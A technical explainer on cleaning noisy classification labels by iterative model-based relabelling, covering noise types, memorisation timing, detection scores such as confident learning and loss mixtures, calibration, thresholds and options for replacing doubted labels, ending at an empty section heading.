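# Relabelling noisy training data over several rounds: how it works, how it goes wrong and how to keep it in check

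## Wrong labels and the relabelling loop

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. In classification, the usual setting, each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label that names its class, and the model learns to predict the label from the input. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song et al., 2020) cites rates between 8% and 38.5% for real-world datasets. A large neural network can fit all of these labels, including the wrong ones, which makes it less accurate on new examples.

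One remedy is to use the model to clean its own training data. The practitioner trains a model on the noisy labels, uses its confidence (the probability it assigns to a label) to find labels that look wrong, replaces them, trains again and repeats. This avoids having people recheck the whole dataset, but it is risky because the corrections come from a model trained on the errors.

### Where wrong labels come from

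Much label noise comes from people who work fast for little money. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The base pay was three cents for ten images. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. All three workers agreed on only 60% of the images, but taking the majority vote reduced the error rate to 9%. Fatigue, lapses of attention and limited expertise all contribute to such errors, according to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026).

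Web scraping takes labels from text near each example instead of using annotators. Clothing1M, a collection of a million product photographs, gets its labels from the sellers' descriptions. *Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2018) used it as a test bed, and Wei and colleagues list its estimated noise rate as 38%.

Automatic labelling is the newest source of wrong labels. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues prompted the language model Llama-3-70b to label SemEval, a dataset about semantic relationships in text, without showing it any worked examples. About half the labels were wrong, compared with 16% of those produced by 164 rules that experts had written by hand. Newer systems still make many errors on fiddly tasks. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting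 for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), language models marked the names of people, places and the like in a text collection called OntoNotes. The three resulting sets of labels scored between 60.7 and 70.8 on F1, a measure that reaches 100 only when a model finds every name and marks nothing else. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) also lists faulty sensors and deliberate manipulation as causes.

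### Random and systematic noise

For cleaning, the most important property of label errors is whether they depend on what the examples look like. Random errors do not. In the simplest kind of random noise, called symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a photograph of a truck keeps the label "truck" with probability 80% and gets each of the nine other labels with probability 20%/9, or about 2.2%.

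Class-dependent noise is also random, but the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class. If annotators tend to mix up trucks and cars, for example, 20% of the truck photographs might be labelled "automobile" and none "frog", with every truck photograph equally likely to be mislabelled.

With systematic noise, similar examples get the same wrong label. Suppose annotators call every pickup an automobile and every lorry a truck. If pickups make up a fifth of the trucks, the share of wrong labels is again 20%, but they are all in one recognisable group.

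Papers use different names for these kinds of noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls symmetric noise "completely at random", class-dependent noise "at random" and noise that also depends on the example's features "not at random". Other papers call the last kind "instance-dependent". Social scientists use "systematic" more loosely, for any error in a consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a language model that consistently misclassifies certain topics, which would also be systematic noise in the narrow sense.

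Real label noise is mostly a mixture of types. In the labels that Wei and colleagues bought, trucks and automobiles were confused with each other far more often than other pairs, and statistical tests showed that the errors also depended on the individual image. Ye and colleagues found that the language model's errors followed relationships between the classes, unlike the artificial noise they compared it with. Most experiments on label cleaning add symmetric or class-dependent noise to a clean dataset, because the experimenter then knows every true label, so their results describe an easier case than real noise.

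### Why a model trained on wrong labels can find them

A model can correct the data it learned from because neural networks tend to fit the pattern that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on two image datasets after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked while the networks still fitted the training set poorly, then fell as they went on to fit the random labels.

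This order follows from how training updates the network. For each example and class, the update is proportional to the gap between the model's current probability and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a ten-class problem has 1,000 truck photographs, of which 800 are labelled "truck" and 200 have labels scattered over the other nine classes. At the start, the model gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Each correctly labelled photograph pushes the probability of "truck" up with a weight of 0.9, and each mislabelled one pushes it down with a weight of 0.1. The totals are 720 up and 20 down, so the model quickly moves towards predicting "truck" for images that look like trucks.

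When that probability reaches 0.8, the two sides balance at 160 each, and the features that trucks share can't lower the error any further. But each mislabelled photograph still pulls with a force of 0.8, against 0.2 for a correctly labelled one. A large enough network can respond to that pull by fitting details found only in single photographs, which is memorisation. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the same sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier when the data have many dimensions, with correctly labelled examples dominating the early adjustments and wrongly labelled ones dominating later.

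In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the two phases on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with 20% symmetric noise. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the images with wrong labels. Its predictions differed from the training labels on 21% of all images. These figures imply that about 92% of the disagreements marked a wrong label and supplied the true one. By epoch 18 the network had memorised half of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it had memorised 98% of them, so its disagreements with the training labels would reveal almost none of the errors, and its test accuracy had fallen from a best of 97.3% to 85.5%.

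Small language models behave similarly. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained one on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the additions with wrong training answers, and it began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

Networks strongly tend to learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels, but there are exceptions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on arithmetic with remainders and computed every update from the whole dataset. In the first epochs the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones, and a similar test on MNIST gave the same result. Most practical training uses small random batches, for which there is much more evidence that networks learn patterns first. Still, their result is a good reason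 to measure the order on one's own data before relying on it.

The type of noise also matters, because the "pattern" is the label that prevails among examples that look alike. Symmetric noise rarely changes which label that is. With ten classes and 80% noise, the true label still covers 20% of a class and each wrong one only about 9%. After five epochs at that noise rate, Baygorrea and Gomes's network still predicted the true digit for 83% of the wrongly labelled images. When all the errors in a class go to one other class, the true label loses its majority at 50% noise. With systematic noise, the overall noise rate is a poor guide to whether the true label prevails. If every pickup is labelled "automobile", then "automobile" is the pattern for pickups, and relabelling with a confident model will keep the error.

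### The loop

An example's given label is the one it came with, its current label is the one it has at the start of a round, and its true label is the correct one, which the person cleaning the data usually does not know. The proposed label, which many papers call a pseudo-label, is the one the model would put in place of the current label.

1. Train a model on the current labels, which at the outset are the given labels.
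2. Score every example by recording the probability that the model assigns to each class.
3. Select the examples whose current label looks wrong, for instance those for which the model puts a high probability on some other class.
4. Relabel the selected examples with their proposed labels. Each replacement is a flip.
5. Retrain on the new set of labels.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

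In short pseudo-code, with a fixed confidence threshold as the selection rule:

```
labels = given_labels
model  = train(inputs, labels)

repeat                                      # one pass = one round
    for each example i:
        proposed, confidence = predict(model, inputs[i])
        if proposed != labels[i] and confidence > threshold:
            labels[i] = proposed            # a flip
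    model = train(inputs, labels)           # start from fresh weights
until stopping_rule
```

The scores used to relabel an example may come from a model that trained on it or from one that did not, and the threshold for changing a label may be high or low. A wrongly changed label goes into the next round's training data and can contribute to confirmation bias, meaning that the model becomes more confident in its own mistakes.

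The relabelling loop comes from self-training, in which a model learns from a small labelled set, labels a larger unlabelled pool and then trains on its own labels. Between 2018 and 2020 several groups adapted the idea to data in which every example has a label but some labels are wrong. Li and colleagues trained in three iterations and, from the second on, dropped examples with a given label to which the previous model had assigned a low probability. Han, Luo and Wang (2019), in *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels*, alternated between training and correcting labels, but also kept training on the given labels because corrected labels can be wrong on hard examples.

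*Iterative Label Improvement* (Haase-Schütz, Stal and colleagues, 2020) describes the method closest to the loop above. The researchers trained a network, replaced labels with its predictions (all of them, or only those above a confidence threshold), and retrained from scratch, usually for up to ten iterations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30% to 90% artificial noise, the loop generally beat a single round of training on the noisy labels. It failed at some of the highest noise rates and wherever the first network was less accurate than the labels it had trained on. The paper states that the method requires the network's predictions to have a lower error rate than the training labels.

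### Repairs, breaks and the rule for a useful round

In an invented dataset of 10,000 labels, 2,000 are wrong, so label accuracy is 80%. In round one the loop flips 1,500 labels. It corrects 1,000 wrong labels, changes 200 wrong labels to a different wrong label, and makes 300 right labels wrong. A flip that corrects a wrong label is called a repair, and a flip that makes a right label wrong is called a break.

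| Fate of the label in round one | Labels | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flipped to the true label (repair) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wrong, flipped to another wrong label | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, flipped to a wrong label (break) | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong, left alone | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left alone | 7,700 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,700 |

The round repairs 1,000 labels and breaks 300, a net gain of 700 that raises label accuracy from 80% to 87%. Of the 1,300 labels that are wrong after the round, 800 were already wrong and did not change, 200 went from one wrong label to another, and 300 were correct before.

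A round improves the labels only if the proposed labels are right more often than the current ones on the flipped examples, since only those examples affect the total. In round one, the proposed labels were right on 1,000 of the 1,500 flips (67%) and the current labels on 300 (20%), so the round produced a net gain of 1,000 − 300 = 700 correct labels.

Relabelling therefore has to choose the true label as well as find the wrong one. In round one, 80% of the flipped labels were wrong. If the model had proposed the true label for only 250 of those 1,200 wrong labels, the round would have repaired 250 labels and broken 300, leaving the data slightly worse. With only two classes, the alternative to a wrong label is always the true one, so a round improves the data as long as it flips more wrong labels than right ones.

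By the same rule, Haase-Schütz and colleagues' precondition is stricter than necessary when the loop changes only some labels. Replacing every label with the model's prediction improves the labels exactly when the model is more accurate overall than they are, but a loop that changes only some labels needs the model to be more accurate on those alone. One of their experiments fits this. When they trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images), its accuracy on clean validation images was lower than that of its training labels, and the loop failed at most noise rates. At 70% and 80% noise, a version that replaced labels only when confidence exceeded 0.9 still raised accuracy above that of the training labels.

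In real data the true labels are unknown, so a practitioner can only estimate the two shares by checking a random sample of flips by hand. In a sample of 100 flips from round one of the invented example, the checker would expect to find the proposed label right in about 67, the current label right in about 20 and neither right in about 13.

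## Choosing which labels to doubt

The loop chooses which labels to replace using a score that ranks the current labels from most to least doubtful. The score can come from the model's probability for the current label, the model's predicted class, the labels of similar examples or the model's behaviour over the course of training. All of these work best before the model memorises the wrong labels. The examples below use one invented image, currently labelled "dog", to which a model gives the probabilities dog 0.40, fox 0.55 and cat 0.05.

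### Loss on the current label

The loss of an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives its current label:

```
loss = -ln p(current label)
```

A label to which the model assigns probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one to which it assigns 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The dog image has a loss of 0.92. Wrong labels tend to have high losses until the model memorises them.

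Ranking by loss does not show where the wrong labels begin. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, find the cut by fitting two bell curves, a Gaussian mixture, to the losses of all the training examples. One curve covers the low losses of clean labels and the other the high losses of wrong ones. A standard fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, sets each curve's mean, spread and share of the examples. The probability that a label is clean is the low curve's part of the combined height at that loss:

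```
P(clean | loss) = a1*N1(loss) / (a1*N1(loss) + a2*N2(loss))
```

N1 and N2 are the heights of the low and high curves, and a1 and a2 are their shares of the examples. Suppose the low curve holds 80% of the examples, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the high curve holds 20%, with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6. A loss of 0.11 gives a clean probability above 99.9%, and a loss of 3.0 gives practically zero. The dog image has a clean probability of 9%. The clean probability is 0.5 at a loss of about 0.8, where the model gives the current label a probability of 0.45. DivideMix treats a label as suspect when its clean probability is below 0.5, or below 0.6 in the runs with 90% noise.

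Correct labels on hard examples, such as a dog photographed from behind in poor light, also have high losses. The filter therefore removes many correct labels, which Song and colleagues call over-cleaning. *Salvage Reusable Samples from Noisy Data for Robust Learning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2020) divides the high-loss images by how certain the prediction is, measured by the standard deviation of the class probabilities. With three classes, the probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.40, while 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 have one of 0.05. A high standard deviation suggests a wrong label or a hard example, and a low one suggests an image that belongs to none of the classes, such as a distribution map among photographs of birds. The method does not separate hard examples from mislabelled ones, so it relabels both.

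The loss also becomes less useful for finding wrong labels as training goes on. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which were wrong. After two epochs, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one 98% of the time. After 40 epochs, this fell to 76% (chance is 50%). Class-dependent noise can make the loss less useful sooner, because a network may fit the noise within the first few epochs, leaving the mixture model almost only near-zero losses to separate.

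### Confident learning

A model may be habitually surer about some classes than others, so a single cut-off can be too strict for one class and too loose for another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, give each class its own threshold, the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label:

```
t(j) = mean of p(j) over all examples whose current label is j
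```

Suppose five images labelled "dog" have dog probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. The threshold for "dog" is the mean of these probabilities, 0.80. Five images labelled "fox" have fox probabilities of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so the threshold for "fox" is 0.45. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.75. This example follows the image with a dog probability of 0.40.

The method assigns an example to a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, it picks the most probable of them. The dog image's fox probability of 0.55 is above the fox threshold of 0.45, while its dog and cat probabilities fall short of theirs, so the method counts it as "labelled dog, likely fox" and flags the label as doubtful. An image labelled dog with probabilities of 0.52 for dog and 0.46 for fox would be counted the same way, although the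 model's top class is dog. An image with dog 0.42, fox 0.43 and cat 0.15 reaches no threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

These counts form a matrix with a row for each current label and a column for each likely true label. Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "dog", and the method counts 600 as likely dogs, 120 as likely foxes and 30 as likely cats. The other 250 clear no threshold. Scaling the row up to 1,000 gives 800 dogs, 160 foxes and 40 cats, so an estimated 200 of the dog labels are wrong. One variant then flags the labels of the 200 images with the lowest dog probability. Another flags the 160 images whose fox probability exceeds their dog probability by the most, and the 40 chosen the same way for cat.

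The probabilities must be held-out predictions, made by a model that did not train on the example. A model that has memorised the label "dog" for this image would give "dog" a probability near 1, which hides the error and also raises the threshold for "dog". Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three, score the fourth, and repeat until every example has a held-out prediction, which takes four training runs.

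On CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent noise, Northcutt and colleagues found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels. Of all the labels they doubted, 67% to 70% were wrong and the rest were right, so automatically flipping every doubted label could have made many right labels wrong. Real data can be harder. In a random sample of 500 doubted labels from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, human checkers found a problem with 58%. Some of those problems were overlapping classes or images showing several objects, which no single replacement label fixes. The largest group of suspected errors was 645 images labelled "projectile" that probably showed missiles.

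*Confident Learning* includes a proof that the method finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of each error depends only on the true class. Systematic noise breaks this condition, and held-out predictions do not help, because a model trained on three quarters of the mislabelled pickups will predict "automobile" for the rest. When Li, Fan and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, to a similar class, only 56% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong.

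*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied confident learning to the test sets of common benchmarks and had crowd workers check the labels it flagged. Most of the errors were consistent mislabelling rather than random noise, which supports estimating a separate error rate for each pair of classes.

### Disagreement between prediction and label

The simplest rule doubts a label whenever the model's most probable class is a different one. The dog image is doubtful because 0.55 is more than 0.40. The margin turns this yes-or-no answer into a ranking:

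```
margin = (largest score among the other classes) - (score of the current label)
```

The scores are usually logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. A difference of logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so the dog image has a margin of ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.32. A positive margin means that the network's prediction differs from the label. Some cleaning methods skip the ranking and retrain only on the examples whose labels match the predictions.

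Li, Fan and colleagues measured what share of the labels this rule doubts at different stages of training, alongside a rule that doubts a label when most of the ten nearest examples carry another one:

| Share of labels doubted | CIFAR-100, original labels | CIFAR-10, crowd labels, 39.4% wrong | CIFAR-10, symmetric noise, 58.4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, after 2 epochs | 8.8% | 39.5% | 61.0% |
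| Disagreement, after 40 epochs | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Neighbour rule, after 2 epochs | 10.0% | 45.0% | 84.9% |
| Neighbour rule, after 40 epochs | 0.0% | 9.0% | 25.0% |

After two epochs, the share of labels the model disagrees with is a good estimate of the share that are wrong in the noisy datasets. Disagreement is less reliable for identifying which labels are wrong, since missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in the total. The first column shows only false alarms. The model disagreed with 8.8% of CIFAR-100's original labels, all of which the experiment treats as correct. On a problem with many similar classes, that much disagreement is not evidence of label noise. After 40 epochs the model had learned to reproduce nearly all its training labels, so disagreement no longer helped to detect the wrong ones.

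### Labels of near neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, before it predicts a class, and similar inputs end up with similar features. Kong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, find the k training examples with the closest features and take the most common label among them:

```
neighbour label = the class with the most votes among the k nearest examples
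```

If an image is labelled "dog" but seven of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "fox", two "dog" and one "cat", the vote is "fox" and the image's label is doubtful. This vote does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can help where the model's probabilities are very inaccurate.

The exact voting rule matters at high noise rates. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, an average of only four in ten neighbours from an image's true class carry the true label. A rule that requires half of the ten neighbours to support a label would therefore flag about 63% of the correct labels. Together with almost all the wrong ones, that comes to about 85% of the dataset, close to the 84.9% in the table. The most-common-label rule is much safer here, because each wrong label gets fewer than one vote on average. Kong and colleagues also reduce the noise among the voters by using only the examples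 with the lowest accumulated loss in each class.

It is better to look for neighbours using features from an early checkpoint or an earlier layer than the last features of a model that has memorised wrong labels. Kong and colleagues found that deep intermediate layers still held useful features after training on noisy labels, and that these worked better than the shallow layers or the final outputs. Li, Fan and colleagues used the features that feed the final classifier, and found that the signal largely collapsed once the model had memorised the wrong labels. Memorisation changed those features more than the activations of earlier layers.

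Neighbours cannot expose an error that they share, such as the label "automobile" on every pickup.

### The history of predictions

A model that has memorised a wrong label may have predicted the true one for many epochs beforehand. Suppose the probabilities for the dog image over four epochs are these:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
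| fox | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.485 |

The average probabilities still favour "fox", so the label "dog" remains doubtful, even though its loss of only 0.05 at the last epoch makes it look safe.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes the area under the margin and confident learning as two prominent detection methods. The area under the margin is the mean of an image's margins across epochs. For the dog image the four margins are 2.08, 1.61, −0.54 and −3.17, and their mean is almost zero because the last value largely cancels the first two. A single epoch has less influence on an average of probabilities, because a probability cannot change by more than 1 however far the logits move.

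Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such combinations on image and tabular data. With each method, they flagged as many labels as were wrong and measured the share of errors missed. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and 1,600 of the 2,000 flagged labels are among them, the method has missed 20% of the errors. Averaging the probabilities over all epochs and then taking the margin was the most reliable method, though no method was best in every case. The ranking changed with the noise type, the number of classes, the network and the length of training. Held-out predictions did not consistently improve detection, and most methods other than confident learning worked better with predictions recorded from a single model trained on all the data. Using a single model also saves several training runs, but the recorded predictions need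 to cover the epochs before memorisation.

The history signal can cast doubt on correct labels of rare or difficult examples, because the model learns those late too. The signal can also miss systematic errors.

Li, Fan and colleagues developed a test that can be used when only the finished model is available, without checkpoints. It uses the gradient, which lists how much each of the network's parameters would change if it trained on the example once more. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but leaves its pattern across the parameters largely intact, so the test rescales gradients to a common size. It then compares the example's pattern with the average pattern of each class, tries the closest other class as the label, and flags the current label as doubtful if the new one fits better.

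On the crowd labels for CIFAR-10, the gradient test found 72% of the wrong labels, even though the model had memorised 99% of them, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It works less well on text and on errors between similar classes. If an early checkpoint is available, the test is largely unnecessary, because the plain loss after two epochs separated wrong labels from right ones better than the gradient test did after 40.

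### What a confidence of 0.95 means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.95 are correct. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

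Networks trained on noisy labels are often overconfident because the training loss keeps falling as the probability they assign to each current label approaches 1. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a network that has memorised the dataset is nearly 100% confident in its training labels, even though only 80% of them are right.

Before memorisation, a model can instead be underconfident. In the earlier truck example, the probability of "truck" levelled off at 0.8, even for photographs that clearly show a truck. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports similar underconfidence. Without added noise, the models' confidence was on average 6.6 points above their accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% symmetric noise, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. Each noisy setting had only one run, and the calibration step also used noisy labels, which may account for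 part of the effect.

A confidence threshold of 0.95 can let through many wrong proposed labels if the model is overconfident, and almost no proposed labels if it is underconfident. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, a model that perfectly reproduces the noisy label frequencies never gives any class a confidence above 0.80. It gives a proposed label that is 95% likely to be true a confidence of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.022, or about 0.76.

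Recalibrating the model on a validation set is the standard remedy, but the validation labels may be noisy as well. *LWCal* (2026) shows that common recalibration methods become unreliable in that case. Its own method gives less weight to validation labels that the model's held-out score contradicts, so it partly relies on the model to judge the labels that should be judging the model. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead estimates the true accuracy in each confidence group from the accuracy on noisy labels. That requires only an average noise rate for the group. For symmetric noise with rate r and K classes the correction works out as:

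```
true accuracy = (noisy accuracy - r/(K-1)) / (1 - r - r/(K-1))
```

With ten classes and 20% noise, an accuracy of 0.76 on the noisy labels corresponds to a true accuracy of about 0.95.

Even perfect calibration does not make 95% of the flips correct. The loop flips a label only where the model disagrees with it, and disagreement is more common where the model is wrong. Take 10,000 examples on which the model is 95% accurate, and assume that the model's errors and the label errors are independent:

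| Noise rate | Repairs | Breaks | One wrong label for another (at most) | Share of flips that are repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 25 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 100 | 79% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 300 | 200 | 88% |

At a noise rate of 5%, the model is wrong on 500 examples, 475 of which had a correct label, so the flips break as many labels as they repair. A calibrated confidence of 0.95 is too low a threshold for a dataset with 2% noise, because its labels are already 98% accurate. If the model has learned the same mistakes as the labels, flipping repairs fewer labels for the same number broken.

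### Strict and loose thresholds

Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, describes 0.9 and 0.95 as the typical cut-offs for turning model predictions into labels. High values limit the number of mistakes but leave many wrong labels in place. An invented dataset with 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them wrong, shows the trade-off:

| Threshold | Flips | Repairs | Breaks | Wrong to another wrong | Net gain |
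|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 560 | 25 | 15 | 535 |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 1,020 | 120 | 60 | 900 |
| 0.60 | 2,200 | 1,400 | 620 | 180 | 780 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 460 repairs and 95 breaks. Lowering it again to 0.60 adds 380 repairs and 500 breaks, so the extra flips do more harm than good. This is easy to miss in the totals because the 0.60 setting still has a large net gain, but hand-checking a small sample from each confidence band would reveal it. There is also reason to keep the threshold above the point of maximum net gain, because every break goes into the next round's training data.

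Most of the examples that a strict threshold leaves out are hard ones near the boundary between classes. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in training with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, where existing methods discard proposed labels with low confidence. The researchers trained a small additional network to pick out useful discarded examples and correct their proposed labels, then returned these examples to training. The error rate fell in all 30 combinations of method and dataset, by 1.5 percentage points on average and by at most 5. Returning the selected examples with their original proposed labels gave worse results than leaving them out.

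This is evidence that hard examples are worth recovering, but not that lowering the threshold is the way to recover them. The setting also differs from relabelling, because an unlabelled example below the threshold is left out of that training step, whereas an example in the relabelling loop keeps its current label, which may be wrong, and the next model trains on it.

Another way to avoid neglecting hard classes is to adapt the threshold to each class or to the stage of training. In the baseline results of Jiang and colleagues, on CIFAR-100 with 100 labelled images, a method with a fixed threshold had an error rate of 53.2%, against 42.7% for one that adapts by class and 38.1% for one that adjusts its thresholds as training proceeds. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, the fixed threshold did slightly better, at 55.1% against 57.8% and 57.4%, but the gap was not much larger than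 the variation between runs. Adaptive thresholds are worth trying when the model's confidence differs a lot between classes, but they don't always do better.

The purpose of the labels also matters. Kurbucz considers a researcher who uses predicted group membership to estimate an effect, such as the difference in income between two groups. In every case he examined, turning probabilities into firm labels at a cut-off shrank the estimated effect. The mount of shrinkage depends on the cut-off, and the researcher can calculate it in advance. For that use, he recommends keeping the probabilities if they are calibrated.

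## Deciding what to put in place of a doubted label

Once a label looks wrong, the practitioner can keep it, drop the example, drop only the label, replace the label outright, or mix it with the proposed one. For the image currently labelled "dog", with model probabilities of dog 0.40, fox 0.55 and cat 0.05, the options are:

| Option | What the next model trains on | Sensible when |
|---|---|---|
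| Keep | "dog" | the doubt is weak, or the labels are more accurate than the model |
| Drop the example | nothing | the label is probably wrong, the true one is unclear, and similar examples are plentiful |
| Drop only the label | the image without a label | the same holds, but examples are scarce and the training method can use unlabelled ones |
| Replace | "fox" | there is strong evidence against "dog" and also for "fox" |
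| Mix | part "dog", part "fox" | the evidence is divided |

A person can also check the example if it is rare or a mistake would be costly.

### Dropping and replacing

Dropping an example avoids the harder part of relabelling, which is finding the true label. In the experiments of Li, Fan and colleagues, the gradient test proposed the true class for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, and for only 39% in the worst setting. Suppose the test flags 100 labels, 95 of them wrong, and proposes the true class for 73% of those 95. Replacing all 100 corrects about 69 labels, makes 5 correct labels wrong and changes 26 wrong labels to other wrong labels, leaving 31 wrong. Dropping the 100 examples removes all 95 errors but also loses 5 correctly labelled examples.

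Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 points and a maximum of 47. Removing the same number of random examples did not help.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports the opposite result. Dropping suspect examples never improved the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen removed app above one that stayed in the store. Dropping the small group of examples that the detection methods flagged in common lowered the AUC by 0.0003 from a baseline of 0.7927, while dropping a larger group flagged by one method lowered it by 0.0232. Flipping the labels in the small group changed little.

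The paper gives three reasons. The overlap was under 1% of the apps, the larger groups contained useful examples, and the test labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Li, Fan and colleagues had precise flags and knew the true labels. A practitioner without those advantages should drop a small batch first and measure the effect on a test set with checked labels.

Replacement can also make correct labels wrong. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, describe a satellite photograph of a meadow that looked like a forest. A language model had correctly labelled it "meadow", but all the existing correction methods they tested changed the label to "forest".

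### The current label as evidence

Outright replacement ignores the fact that someone or something chose the current label, which is usually evidence for it. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines the model's prediction with an estimate of how labels go wrong, using Bayes' rule:

```
score(c) = P(true class is c, according to the model)
         * P(current label, if the true class is c)
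```

Suppose annotators write "dog" for 95% of dogs, 10% of foxes and 5% of cats. For the image labelled "dog", multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives scores of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for dog, 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 for fox and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for cat. Scaling the scores to a total of 1 gives "dog" a probability of 87%, although the model's top prediction is "fox". Annotators would have to call more than 69% of foxes "dog" before "fox" became the better choice.

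The paper found that the model's prediction alone was not enough to repair labels reliably. The rule needs a model that predicts the true class. If the model has learned the annotators' errors, the rule counts those errors twice. The rule also needs error rates for each class, which can be estimated from a count matrix like the one in confident learning.

### Mixing the two labels

A mixed label is a list of probabilities, known as a soft label:

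```
new label = w * current label + (1 - w) * proposed label
```

The weight w is the trust in the current label. DivideMix uses the mixture-model clean probability, which was 0.09 for the dog image. The current label counts as dog 1, fox 0 and cat 0, and the model's probabilities serve as the proposed label:

| Class | Current | Proposed | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 0.45 |
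| fox | 0 | 0.55 | 0.09 × 0 + 0.91 × 0.55 = 0.50 |
| cat | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 × 0 + 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

The training loss is the sum of −ln p over the three classes, weighted by these proportions, so the next model is trained to give "fox" and "dog" about equal probability for this image. "Fox" has the largest proportion whenever w is below 0.13.

DivideMix applies the formula only to labels whose w is at least 0.5 and treats the rest as suspect. The current class therefore keeps at least half of the total, so mixing softens a label without changing its top class. The method drops suspect labels and keeps their images as unlabelled data, with the average prediction of two networks as the training target.

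It also sharpens both kinds of target by squaring each probability and rescaling, which would turn the new label above into dog 0.45, fox 0.55 and almost nothing for cat. Sharpening matters when a model trains on its own latest prediction, because without it the mixture's pull on each class is w times that of the current label. With w = 0.09, the unsharpened mixture weakens the pull towards "dog" by 91% but adds none towards "fox". In the relabelling loop, a fresh model trains on stored labels, so the proposed label has an effect even without sharpening.

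### Blending over several rounds

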